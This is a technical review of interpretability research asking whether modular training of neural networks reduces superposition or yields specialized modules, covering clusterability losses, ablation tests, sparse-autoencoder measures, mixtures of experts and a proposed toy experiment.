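A modular weight matrix doesn't by itself keep features inside modules. The simplest counterexample is the identity matrix, which passes each neuron's activation to a single neuron in the next layer. It has no connections between modules and gets the best possible clusterability score. If the activations are nonnegative, the ReLU doesn't change them, so every direction in the layer reaches the next layer intact, including directions that spread over all 1,000 neurons.

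Dense matrices before and after a block-diagonal one make this more likely. In the earlier example with two blocks, the outputs were 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂, x₃ + 2x₄ and 2x₃ + x₄. Suppose a dense matrix in the previous layer represents a feature by setting all four inputs to 0.5. The outputs are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the feature is present in both blocks. A dense matrix in the next layer can then recombine its parts.

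The clusterability score of Golechha and colleagues covers one weight matrix at a time, which limits what it can show. In their language models, they made the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers modular. But the residual stream connects these layers to the attention heads and embeddings, which can write a feature across all the modules. To keep a feature in one module, a network would need matching modules in every layer along the feature's path, with no dense matrix between them.

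### Blocks that form without modular training

The perpendicular blocks that Elhage and colleagues saw in toy models have a general explanation. Scherlis and colleagues prove that such blocks must form whenever a network uses all its capacity, in the sense that the capacities of its features add up to d. After a suitable rotation and reordering of features, W is then block-diagonal. Features in different blocks are perpendicular, and each block forms a tight frame, which means that its features have the smallest total overlap possible for their lengths. (In some cases there is only one block, which covers the whole layer.)

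Trained toy models come close to this condition. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions. They proved that if the sum is exact, each feature is an eigenvector of WWᵀ. Features with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. For example, if rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis, the eigenvalues are 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the axis. When features were very rare, the match was less exact because some features spread over several eigenvalues.

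These blocks need not align with the neuron axes. In the game example, a rotation could make all three neurons respond to all five features without changing any overlap. A modularity penalty might only realign the blocks with the neurons.

Such an alignment would be more useful if the blocks were small. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues often form small blocks, such as pairs and pentagons, so with the right axes each neuron would respond to only a few features. In the squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large block, and no choice of axes limits each neuron to a few features. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture could change the block size and so limit polysemanticity. But a module of 25 neurons that holds 100 features is far larger than a pentagon, so its features could still form one large block.

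A nonlinear function on the hidden layer pushes training toward codes that use the neuron axes, but these codes can still cross module boundaries. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy model with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on 4% of inputs or fewer, the model represented each one with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. If the neurons were divided into modules of two and three, only four of those pairs would fall inside a module.

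Such a code would hold fewer features in a modular layer. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, while four modules of 25 neurons have 1,200 pairs in total. With one feature per pair, the modular layer would hold about a quarter as many features, but still 12 per neuron.

### Computing with features in superposition

A layer usually has to combine features into new ones as well as store them, for example by detecting that an image contains both a wheel and a window. Adler and Shavit (2024) ask in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* how many neurons this takes when both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. In one of their tasks, all features are either on or off, and each new feature is on only when two particular input features are both on.

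Their lower bound comes from counting the tasks a network might have to perform. If the network computes F new features, there are F! ways to order its outputs, and its parameters must determine which order it uses. This takes about F log F bits. If the network has a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, it can store a number of bits proportional to d², so it needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons. The bound also holds, with a different constant, if the network may make some errors.

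A layer of d neurons can therefore compute at most about d²/log d new features in this setting. This is far fewer than the number it can store, which can grow exponentially with d.

Modules lower the limit further. If each of k modules computes F/k of the new features, applying the bound to each module gives a total of

k × √((F/k) log(F/k)) ≈ √k × √(F log F)

when F is much larger than k. Four modules need about twice as many neurons as one undivided layer. The reason is that k blocks have only 1/k as many weights as a dense matrix of the same size, and the bound depends on the number of weights. With the number of neurons fixed, the number of features that the layer can compute falls by a factor of about k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 neurons could compute about a million features without modules and 250,000 with four. Either number would leave plenty of superposition.

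The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any task of this kind. A single fixed task may need far fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a one-layer network that computes whether both features are on for every pair of input features, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. As Shi and colleagues explain, each neuron in this construction receives a random subset of the inputs and becomes active only if at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, a linear readout averages the neurons that receive both features.

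In a network of isolated modules, no neuron receives features from two modules, so the network cannot detect combinations of features from different modules. With 400 input features divided equally among four modules, only 19,800 of the 79,800 possible pairs fall inside a module. The network could copy features into other modules, but this would increase the crowding. If each module of 25 neurons had to represent 50 features from other modules as well as its own 100, the minimum total overlap would rise from 1,200 to 3,000.

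The amount of copying a network needs depends on feature influence, Adler and Shavit's term for the number of outputs that an input feature affects. A feature that affects outputs in every module has to reach every module. Features that affect only a few outputs are easier to confine, and Adler and Shavit expect most features in real networks to be like this.

There is some evidence that trained networks spread computations across many neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned to handle all 100. It used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

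If each feature used six neurons chosen at random, about 2% of the features would fit within one of two modules of 25 neurons. A network trained with modules from the start could learn a different code, since each module contains 177,100 possible groups of six neurons. The capacity argument gives no reason to expect superposition to disappear in such a network.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

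Giving each module more neurons than it has features would remove one possible cause of superposition, a shortage of neurons, but random starting weights can still leave neurons with several meanings. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that regularization or noise in the neurons' activations can strengthen these chance overlaps during training. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey of explainability research, summarizes the paper's mathematical result as showing that a constant fraction of the initial overlaps can produce polysemantic neurons.

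Dividing a layer into modules would hardly change the number of initial collisions. Suppose 100 features each start on a randomly chosen neuron out of 400. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a neuron, so the expected number of collisions is about 12.4. Splitting the layer into four modules, each with 25 features and 100 neurons, would only reduce this to 12. Doubling the number of neurons in each module would halve it to 6.

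## Do modules trained for separation take on separate functions?

By July 2025, Golechha and colleagues had dropped their February conclusion that their clusterability loss, which rewards weights inside preassigned clusters, gives the clusters different functions. They did so after comparing their results with those of ordinary networks. One might expect modules trained to be separate to divide up the work, because branches in image networks can specialize without being trained to.

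### How the conclusion changed

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters in networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten classes. The February 2025 paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended this work to language models. On CIFAR-10, some clusters could recognize a class almost on their own, and GPT-2 small often seemed to need only one or two clusters for a correct prediction.

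On 25 July 2025, Golechha and colleagues released a revised version of their 2024 paper with a new title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They withdrew the 2024 paper a day later.

The regularizer itself still worked, in the sense that it separated the clusters' weights. What changed was the interpretation of the tests for function.

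### Switching clusters on and off

In an ON test, the researchers set the activations of every cluster except one to zero. If the network still recognizes trucks, the remaining cluster is sufficient for recognizing trucks. In an OFF test, they ablate only one cluster. If the network can no longer recognize trucks, that cluster was necessary for doing so.

A cluster can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two clusters can each recognize trucks alone. If the network needs both clusters together, each is necessary but not sufficient. All three voting modules in the BIMT network for modular addition were necessary, for example, since removing any of them greatly reduced accuracy. A cluster devoted to trucks should be both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, and neither for most other classes.

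For CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues divided a 64-neuron layer of a small convolutional network into four clusters. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. Another could recognize ships almost by itself and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. But networks trained without the clusterability loss also had groups of neurons that specialized in particular classes, so the specialization can't be attributed to that loss.

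Some specialization is likely in any division of a small layer. Suppose each of the ten classes depended on just two of the 64 neurons. A random division of the neurons into four groups of 16 would, on average, put both neurons in the same group for 2.4 of the classes. A researcher who tested only the modular network might mistake these coincidences for an effect of training.

Accuracy on a single class can also overstate what a cluster does. With the other clusters off, the network might classify nearly every image as a ship and so score close to 100% on ships, even if the remaining cluster couldn't distinguish a ship from a truck. To rule this out, one would also need to measure how often the network misclassifies other images as ships.

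The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in two conflicting ways. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and counted how many of its four clusters could each make a given prediction alone. According to the main text of the July version, only one or two clusters could do this for most predictions in the modular model, while three or four often could in the ordinary one, which would suggest specialization. According to an appendix, however, the same graph shows that three of the four clusters in the modular model could often make the prediction alone, and that the ordinary model had more predictions that no single cluster could make.

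Another result fits neither account well. In the modular GPT-2, no single cluster could make the correct prediction in 80% of cases. That leaves at most 20% of predictions that a cluster could make alone, whether only one cluster could do so or three could. Unless the researchers used different sets of text for the two measurements, at least one of these descriptions must be wrong. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against specialization.

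In the other language-model settings, which included Pythia, modular and ordinary models behaved similarly, though the modular ones were slightly worse when only one or three of the four modules were on. Golechha and colleagues also trained one of Google's Gemma models to answer questions from several categories of chemistry, such as organic and physical. No cluster specialized in a category, with or without modular training, and the modular model performed worse overall.

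Even a successful ON test would be weaker evidence in a transformer than in a simple image classifier. The residual stream carries information around each feed-forward layer, so the model may predict some words correctly with the whole layer switched off, and a cluster that appears sufficient may have contributed nothing. Accuracy with all four clusters off would be a useful baseline.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that modules specialize only if the relevant features are localized. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over four clusters, switching off one cluster reduces the feature's reading by a quarter, and leaving only one on reduces it by three quarters, so no cluster would seem to have its own function. The researchers also suspect that their modularity measure works at the wrong level of detail, and they propose searching for subtasks automatically instead of choosing categories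 such as chemistry topics in advance.

### Smaller circuits

The revised July version keeps one positive result, that circuits are smaller in modular networks. To find the circuit for a class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing it. The effective circuit size is the fraction of the network's parameters that remained. On CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in modular networks, so the modular circuits were about 38% smaller. Results for MNIST were similar.

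Part of this reduction could follow from removing connections. The clustered layer connects 64 neurons to 64 others, so it has 4,096 possible weights. If the four clusters are completely separate, only 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 of these remain. A circuit can then use at most a quarter of the layer's weights, whatever the clusters do.

Golechha and colleagues reply that this layer is a small part of the network. They count 1,024 connections between modules out of 271,424 parameters, or less than 0.4%, and conclude that the circuits must have been reorganized. However, 1,024 is the number of connections inside the modules, and there are 3,072 between them, or about 1.1% of the parameters. Even so, deleting these connections could directly explain the whole difference only if the average modular circuit had fewer than about 5,000 parameters, less than 2% of the network.

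But deleting them can make many other weights useless. The layer before the clustered one has 4,096 inputs and 64 neurons, so it contains 262,144 weights, about 97% of the network. Suppose the circuit for trucks uses only one cluster of the clustered layer. That cluster reads from 16 of the 64 neurons in the previous layer. The other 48 can no longer affect the circuit, so pruning can remove all their incoming weights:

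48 × 4,096 = 196,608

This is 64 times the number of connections that modular training removed. In an ordinary network, the same 16 output neurons could take input from all 64 neurons, and pruning would have to show that each of those connections was dispensable. A modular network could therefore have much smaller circuits even if its clusters were no more specialized than groups in an ordinary network. The small share of deleted weights doesn't rule this out.

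Smaller circuits are still useful because they give researchers fewer weights to examine, but they don't prove that each module has learned a separate function.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that modular networks compute simpler functions. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space where the same neurons are active, and they calculate that modularity reduces the maximum number of these regions. However, they add the numbers of possible activation patterns in different modules when they should multiply them, because any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in another. Two separate modules with two neurons each can have 4 × 4 = 16 patterns, but adding gives 4 + 4 = 8.

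Separating the components of the transformer trained on modular addition did not seem to change the algorithm it learned. The strengths of the different frequencies in its embeddings were very similar to those in an ordinary transformer from earlier work. This comparison concerns only the embeddings, so it does not show whether each module handled its own frequencies.

### Two modules, two digits

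In a trained language model, nobody knows the correct division of labour in advance. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem with their two-digit task, which splits naturally into two parts. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must name one of them, and otherwise it must name the other. Each module could recognize its own digit and pass on only a single bit, whether that digit is odd or even, so almost complete separation is possible.

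In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons, all connected to one another. Between the modules, the researchers allowed only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction. They measured structural modularity with Q, the kind of score that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks. For two equal modules, it simplifies to

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q ranges from 0, when all connections are present, to 0.5, when the modules are completely separate. The table lists Q for several numbers of connections.

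| Connections in each direction | Share of possible connections | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 313 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

They measured functional specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** A probe of a specialized module's activations should identify one digit but not the other.
- **Ablation:** They trained a classifier to identify the digits from both modules, then switched one module off. This should harm recognition of one digit much more than the other.
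- **Correlation:** They kept one digit the same and varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activations remained.

Each measure gives a module one score per digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Subtracting the score for one digit from the score for the other gives the module's specialization, Fᵐ. The specialization of the whole network is

F = |F⁰ − F¹| / 2

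where F⁰ and F¹ are the values for the two modules. For example, suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.33, and their difference is 0.61. If the other module is the mirror image, F is also 0.61. If both modules reveal both digits equally well, F is 0.

On all three measures, specialization stayed weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. The table helps explain why a high Q can mislead. A Q of 0.4 is 80% of the maximum, but it still allows 69 connections in each direction for a task that needs one bit. Going from 69 connections to one raises Q by only about 0.1 but greatly limits how much the modules can exchange.

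The setup also favoured specialization by showing each module only its own digit. When Béna and Goodman showed both digits to both modules, specialization fell substantially. The number of neurons then mattered most, and modules specialized when they were too small for one to recognize both digits alone. With separate inputs, the main factor was the number of connections between modules.

This may help explain the results of Golechha and colleagues. In their language models, every cluster in a feed-forward layer can read from a shared residual stream, so the clusters have access to much the same information. If each cluster is also large enough to perform several functions, there is little pressure on the clusters to specialize. Superposition could reduce that pressure further, because it lets a module hold more features. Neither group of researchers tested whether superposition has this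 effect.

Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave information about the other. Drawing the inputs from different sets of letters increased specialization. Adding a narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased it, possibly because this layer left more of the computation to the modules.

In some networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident module's output was used as the answer. One module often supplied most of the answers, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that supplying the answer and providing context are arguably separate functions, though none of their measures detects this difference.

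A module's specialization can also change while it processes an input. When the digits were constantly visible and the modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed about the same. When the images were noisy, specialization kept falling because each new exchange provided useful information. A test on the final activations could therefore miss specialization that existed a few steps earlier.

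Béna and Goodman's experiments used small networks and only two modules, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. But if structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialization even when the task has an obvious division, we shouldn't assume it does in a language model. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, makes the related point that a modular design ensures that a network can combine its parts, but not that each part specializes.

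### What counts as a function?

A neuron's function can mean what it responds to or how it affects the output. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange grouped neurons by each of these. Methods based on inputs mostly agreed with one another, as did methods based on outputs, but the input-based groups had little in common with the output-based ones.

The ON and OFF tests measure a cluster's effect on the output, while a correlation test measures what a module responds to. A cluster could respond to many kinds of image but affect the score of only one class, or respond to one kind of image and affect several scores. In Béna and Goodman's networks, the measures gave broadly similar results, perhaps because each part of the task had its own input image. In larger networks, anyone claiming that modules have separate functions needs to specify whether they mean what the modules respond to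 or what they affect.

Lange also found that dropout increased modularity much more than other forms of weight regularization, even though dropout does not reward keeping connections inside a module. Lange measured modularity in how neurons behaved, so this result is another reason to run ordinary controls before crediting a clusterability loss or a wiring penalty with producing functional groups.

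### Modular networks with mixed selectivity

Neurons in a modular network can respond to mixtures of variables. In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent neural networks (seRNNs), which give each neuron a position in space. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the system as a very simplified model of the brain under physical constraints.

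Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, examined such networks further. They placed 100 neurons on a three-dimensional grid of 5 × 5 × 4 positions and minimized

task loss + γ Σ |Wᵢⱼ| Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight between two neurons, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cᵢⱼ is their communicability, which accounts for every direct and indirect route between them. Unlike the penalty in BIMT, this penalty depends on indirect routes as well as the length of each connection.

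In one task, the network saw a goal in one of the four corners of a grid. The goal disappeared, and after a delay the network had to choose which of two options was closer to where it had been. Sheeran and colleagues analysed networks that were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The seRNNs became more modular than networks trained with ordinary L₁ regularization. The same was true of spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, when trained to recognize spoken digits.

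Their modules also had a physical basis, since longer connections tended to be weaker. But every hidden neuron received the inputs and contributed to the output. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, shared inputs made functional specialization less likely.

According to Sheeran and colleagues, earlier work found both modular connections and mixed selectivity in seRNNs. Neurons with mixed selectivity respond to a combination of variables, such as the position of the goal and the available options. The networks therefore became modular in structure, but not every neuron was devoted to a single variable.

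A related experiment shows why modular connections are poor evidence of separate functions. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) gave artificial neurons the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They compared 11 types of recurrent network on three decision-making tasks, and took a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5 as a sign of distinct functional subnetworks. But one type that reached this score performed poorly on two of the tasks, so its modules had not successfully divided up those tasks.

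Good performance didn't require strong modularity either. For another type of network, the researchers based the initial weights on recordings of real neurons and used a different communicability penalty. These networks had accuracies of 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% on the three tasks, but were much less modular. Their weights were still highly concentrated in a few connections. The modularity scores aren't directly comparable with Béna and Goodman's, because the highest possible Q depends on the number of modules, and is 0.5 for two equal modules and 0.75 for four.

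Mixed selectivity resembles superposition because in both, one neuron can carry information about several things, but mixed selectivity can arise without any overlap between feature directions. The goal and the options might have perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the neuron axes.

A neuron might also represent a single feature that combines two variables. The goal task requires a network to connect the remembered goal with the options. A neuron that is active only when the goal is at the top right and one option is "right" has mixed selectivity, but the feature it represents could have its own dimension. If the options are two of four directions, there are at most 4 × 6 = 24 combinations of a goal and a pair of options. A network with 100 neurons could represent each combination separately, so it does not need superposition.

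## Has modular training been shown to reduce superposition?

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on networks made modular by a penalty, or apply such a penalty to a toy model whose features are known and outnumber its neurons. Golechha and colleagues left applying SAEs to modular models to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys ways of designing networks to be interpretable, and has headings for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention, but none for modularity penalties.

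### What a direct test would measure

Suppose an ordinary layer represents 400 features with 100 neurons. To find out how modular training changes such a layer, a researcher needs to measure the number of features per dimension, the overlap between feature directions, and the share of each direction that lies in a single module.

When counting features, Shi and colleagues include a set of overlapping features only if a single decoder can recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. They call the largest such number per dimension the packing degree, which depends on the decoder. For example, two rare features stored in opposite directions give a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder if the decoder must recover more than half of each feature's variance. A fair comparison of two networks therefore uses the same type of decoder for both. For toy models, *Emergent phases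 of superposition* (2026) uses a simpler count based on the lengths of the feature directions, in which a feature of nearly zero length adds almost nothing to the total.

The same number of features can overlap by different amounts. Three features in a plane can form an even triangle, with a total squared overlap of 1.5. If two of them almost coincide and the third is perpendicular, the total is about 2. In a modular network, one would add up the overlap separately for pairs of features in the same module and pairs in different modules.

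One can check whether a feature stays in one module by computing the share of its direction's squared length that falls on the neurons of its main module. If neurons 1 and 2 form one module and neurons 3 and 4 another, the direction (2, 1, 1, 0) has a share of (4 + 1)/6, or about 0.83. A direction spread evenly over four modules has a share of 0.25.

The two networks also need the same number of neurons and the same loss, because a network that performs worse may have dropped some features. Their weights should be similar in overall size too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, changes the degree of superposition in toy models. Wiring-length penalties also shrink weights, so an ordinary network with much larger weights would be a poor control.

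### What scores, circuits and diagrams leave out

A clusterability score depends only on the weights between neurons, so a network with two separate modules can get a perfect score even if each module represents five features in superposition, arranged as a pentagon. Golechha and colleagues note that one could extend their score to several layers by matching the clusters in each layer with those in the next. The extended score would show whether signals can cross between modules, but it wouldn't measure how many features each module represents.

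Circuit size is the number of weights in a circuit. A circuit for recognizing trucks can shrink by a third while every neuron in it still helps represent several other features.

Diagrams of trained networks have a similar limitation, because they don't show how many features each connection carries. *Seeing is Believing* says the sparse, modular networks produced by brain-inspired modular training "immediately provide interpretability". That is reasonable for a network that computes a short formula, but a readable diagram doesn't rule out superposition.

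Even a task with known parts may not test superposition. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes networks that had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. With noise that grew with each neuron's activity, the connections split into four groups, one per input. But as in the formula experiments, the inputs were almost never zero, and each hidden layer had 32 neurons for four inputs, so superposition would have helped little.

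### Estimating the number of features with an SAE

In most networks the true features are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train an SAE on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each SAE feature activates over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all features gives each feature's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, and the measure of superposition, ψ, are then

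F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F / N

where N is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, so a layer with two neurons would have ψ = 2. If one feature has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is only about 2.6 and ψ is 1.3. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference, and a ψ above 1 as superposition.

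The measure was tested on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. Because the feature directions were known, reference values could be calculated from the models' weights. The SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with these values. This shows the measure ranks toy models well, though a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the counts are right.

They also checked whether a larger SAE dictionary simply finds more features. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew when the SAE's sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, probably because the SAE split real features into smaller pieces. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether.

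### What changes the number of effective features

In Bereska and colleagues' networks, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Lange found that dropout greatly increased modularity, and Filan and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout were typically more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A single change to training may therefore both increase modularity and reduce superposition. But these results come from different networks, and the accuracy of Bereska and colleagues' networks fell along with the number of features.

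Bereska and colleagues suspect that dropout forces a network to store each feature on several neurons, so that the feature survives when some of them are off. This redundancy would leave room for fewer features. They cite earlier work in which dropout made neurons more polysemantic. If they are right, superposition can fall while individual neurons become harder to interpret.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to mislead it, had no consistent effect on the number of effective features. With two classes of image, the number rose to as much as double, while with ten it fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In one image classifier, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. If a modularity penalty behaves similarly, testing a single layer of a single network could easily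 give the wrong impression.

Some popular test tasks may also have no superposition to remove. Bereska and colleagues gave small transformers fewer and fewer dimensions in which to sort or reverse sequences. The networks lost accuracy instead of representing more features than they had dimensions, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input. In another experiment, a network learning addition modulo 53 started with many effective features, and the number dropped sharply when the network began to solve new examples. Modular training has often been tested on modular addition. If a penalty only changed when the network learned the general rule, this change in timing could look like an effect on superposition when networks are compared after a fixed number of steps.

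### How much depends on the SAE

The measure gives little weight to rare features, which suit superposition best. Bereska and colleagues describe a hypothetical network with 1,000 features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. If its layer had 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, which suggests no superposition, although 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions must overlap. The formula also doesn't include the features' directions, so F stays the same if features move apart while their activations remain unchanged.

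In an early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70m, about 21,000 SAE features were active at some point, but the formula gave 5,600 effective features. (Elsewhere, the paper gives about 10,000 for what seems to be the same layer.) Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with identical SAE settings instead of trusting the absolute numbers.

Using the same SAE settings for modular and non-modular networks may not give a fair comparison, because a modularity penalty can change the scale of the activations. Halving every activation cuts the SAE's squared reconstruction error to a quarter but its sparsity penalty only to a half. The same sparsity coefficient is then twice as strong relative to the reconstruction error, and the SAE may find fewer features for that reason alone. Rescaling both networks' activations to the same average size would avoid this.

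*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a toy setting that SAEs can also merge features that often occur together, because this lowers their reconstruction error. It also found that most widely used measures of polysemanticity fail a basic check when the true concepts are unknown. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting positions score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A study of modular networks would therefore need such SAEs as a control.

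### Mixtures of experts

The closest measured case is Chaudhari and colleagues' toy mixture of experts. Each expert is a small copy of the standard toy model, with its own feature directions Wᵉ. A router multiplies the input by another matrix to give each expert a score, and only the k highest-scoring experts process the input. The output is the weighted average of their reconstructions.

All the models had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 dimensions on every input. The mixtures had four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, or 20 with one, and used one, two or five experts at a time. Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition as

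features per dimension = (1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where m is the number of dimensions in each expert, pₑ is how often the router uses expert e and ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the expert's squared weights. A fully represented feature has a direction of length close to 1, so this sum is roughly the number of features in the expert.

As the number of experts increased, the number of features per dimension fell towards about one, but reconstruction error was higher than the dense model's. With six dimensions in total, a dense model represented ten features and a mixture of experts represented eight. Both used their full capacity, so the mixture had less superposition because it represented fewer features, not because it packed them more efficiently.

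The downward trend may also be partly an artefact of the formula. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average over experts, but the weights already add up to 1. If Chaudhari and colleagues used the weights, dividing by k makes the result half of what it should be for ten experts and a fifth of what it should be for 20. The comparison between the dense model and the model with four experts isn't affected, because k is 1 in both.

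Much superposition remained inside the experts. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions, so each model had one dimension per feature in total. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and only 14 had more than two. Each input went to a single expert, which had to reconstruct every active feature by itself, so it had to represent any feature that might appear alongside its own.

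### Why routing differs from a penalty on weights

When a router sends an input to one expert, the features in the other experts cannot interfere, and the network spends no computation on them, so it can include neurons that it rarely uses. A clusterability or wiring-length penalty doesn't provide this advantage, because every module still processes every input.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each possible combination of active features has its own expert. With 100 features, of which at most two are active at once, there are 4,950 pairs. A network with 4,950 two-dimensional experts could represent every input without superposition while using only two dimensions at a time. This works because the router receives the full, uncompressed input before it selects an expert, whereas a static module of two neurons has no router.

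Individual neurons also seem to represent concepts more cleanly in large language models with experts than in dense ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. They trained small classifiers to detect each concept using between one and 64 neurons. A single neuron from an expert often did almost as well as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The difference was greatest in the models that used the smallest fraction of their experts at a time.

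This is evidence about individual neurons rather than overlap between features, since single-neuron classifiers also do worse when features are perpendicular but not aligned with individual neurons. The comparison may also favour experts. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with more experts had more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the words the router sent it. If 95% of those words are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 if half are. Unless they rebalanced the examples after this filtering, some of the apparent clarity could come from the router. Herbst and colleagues expect some superposition to remain within experts, and possibly between them.

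### Fixed gaps in the connections

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studied a static method on a task with known features. The network received 32 true-or-false inputs, divided into eight clauses of four, and had to determine whether any clause had all four inputs true. The researchers replaced each of the network's eight neurons with two new ones, which divided the old neuron's inputs between them. They then removed some small weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same.

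The original network was right 78.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random and to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together. Grouping by clause also made the overlap matrix of the weights strongly block-diagonal, so different clauses interfered less.

Even a random division helps, because two clauses can collide in a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. If each new neuron receives a random half of the inputs, the chance that it receives all eight is about 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

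Most modular training adds no neurons, so the improvement over the original network is weak evidence about its effect. The comparison between the two ways of dividing the inputs is more relevant, because both networks had 16 neurons and the same number of weights. Keeping the parts of a feature together clearly helped. But Kong and colleagues used the known clauses to choose the groups, whereas training with a modularity penalty would have to find suitable groups without that information.

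### An experiment that could settle the question

A toy model is the natural starting point because its features are known. However, applying the penalty directly to the matrix of feature directions would make the result trivial, because a clusterability score of 1 for that matrix means, by definition, that every feature lies in its assigned module. In a language model, the clustered layers instead receive features from dense layers.

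A better toy network would use a dense matrix to compress 400 rarely active features into 100 numbers, pass those numbers through a clustered layer of 100 ReLU neurons, and reconstruct the features with another dense matrix. Researchers would find each feature's direction in the clustered layer by switching on that feature alone and recording how the activations change. They could then scale every direction to length one and calculate how much the directions overlap.

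The table shows the predictions for each of the three possible outcomes with four modules of 25 neurons. The predictions are based on an ordinary network that represents all 400 features with the smallest possible total overlap, which is 1,200.

| | Less superposition | Superposition moves inside modules | Features run through several modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | Below 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
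| Total squared overlap | Below 1,200 | About 1,200 | About 1,200 |
| Part of the overlap between modules | Small if modules also divide the features | Close to 0 | About 900 |
| Typical share of a feature in its main module | Close to 1 if modules also divide the features | Close to 1 | About 0.3 |
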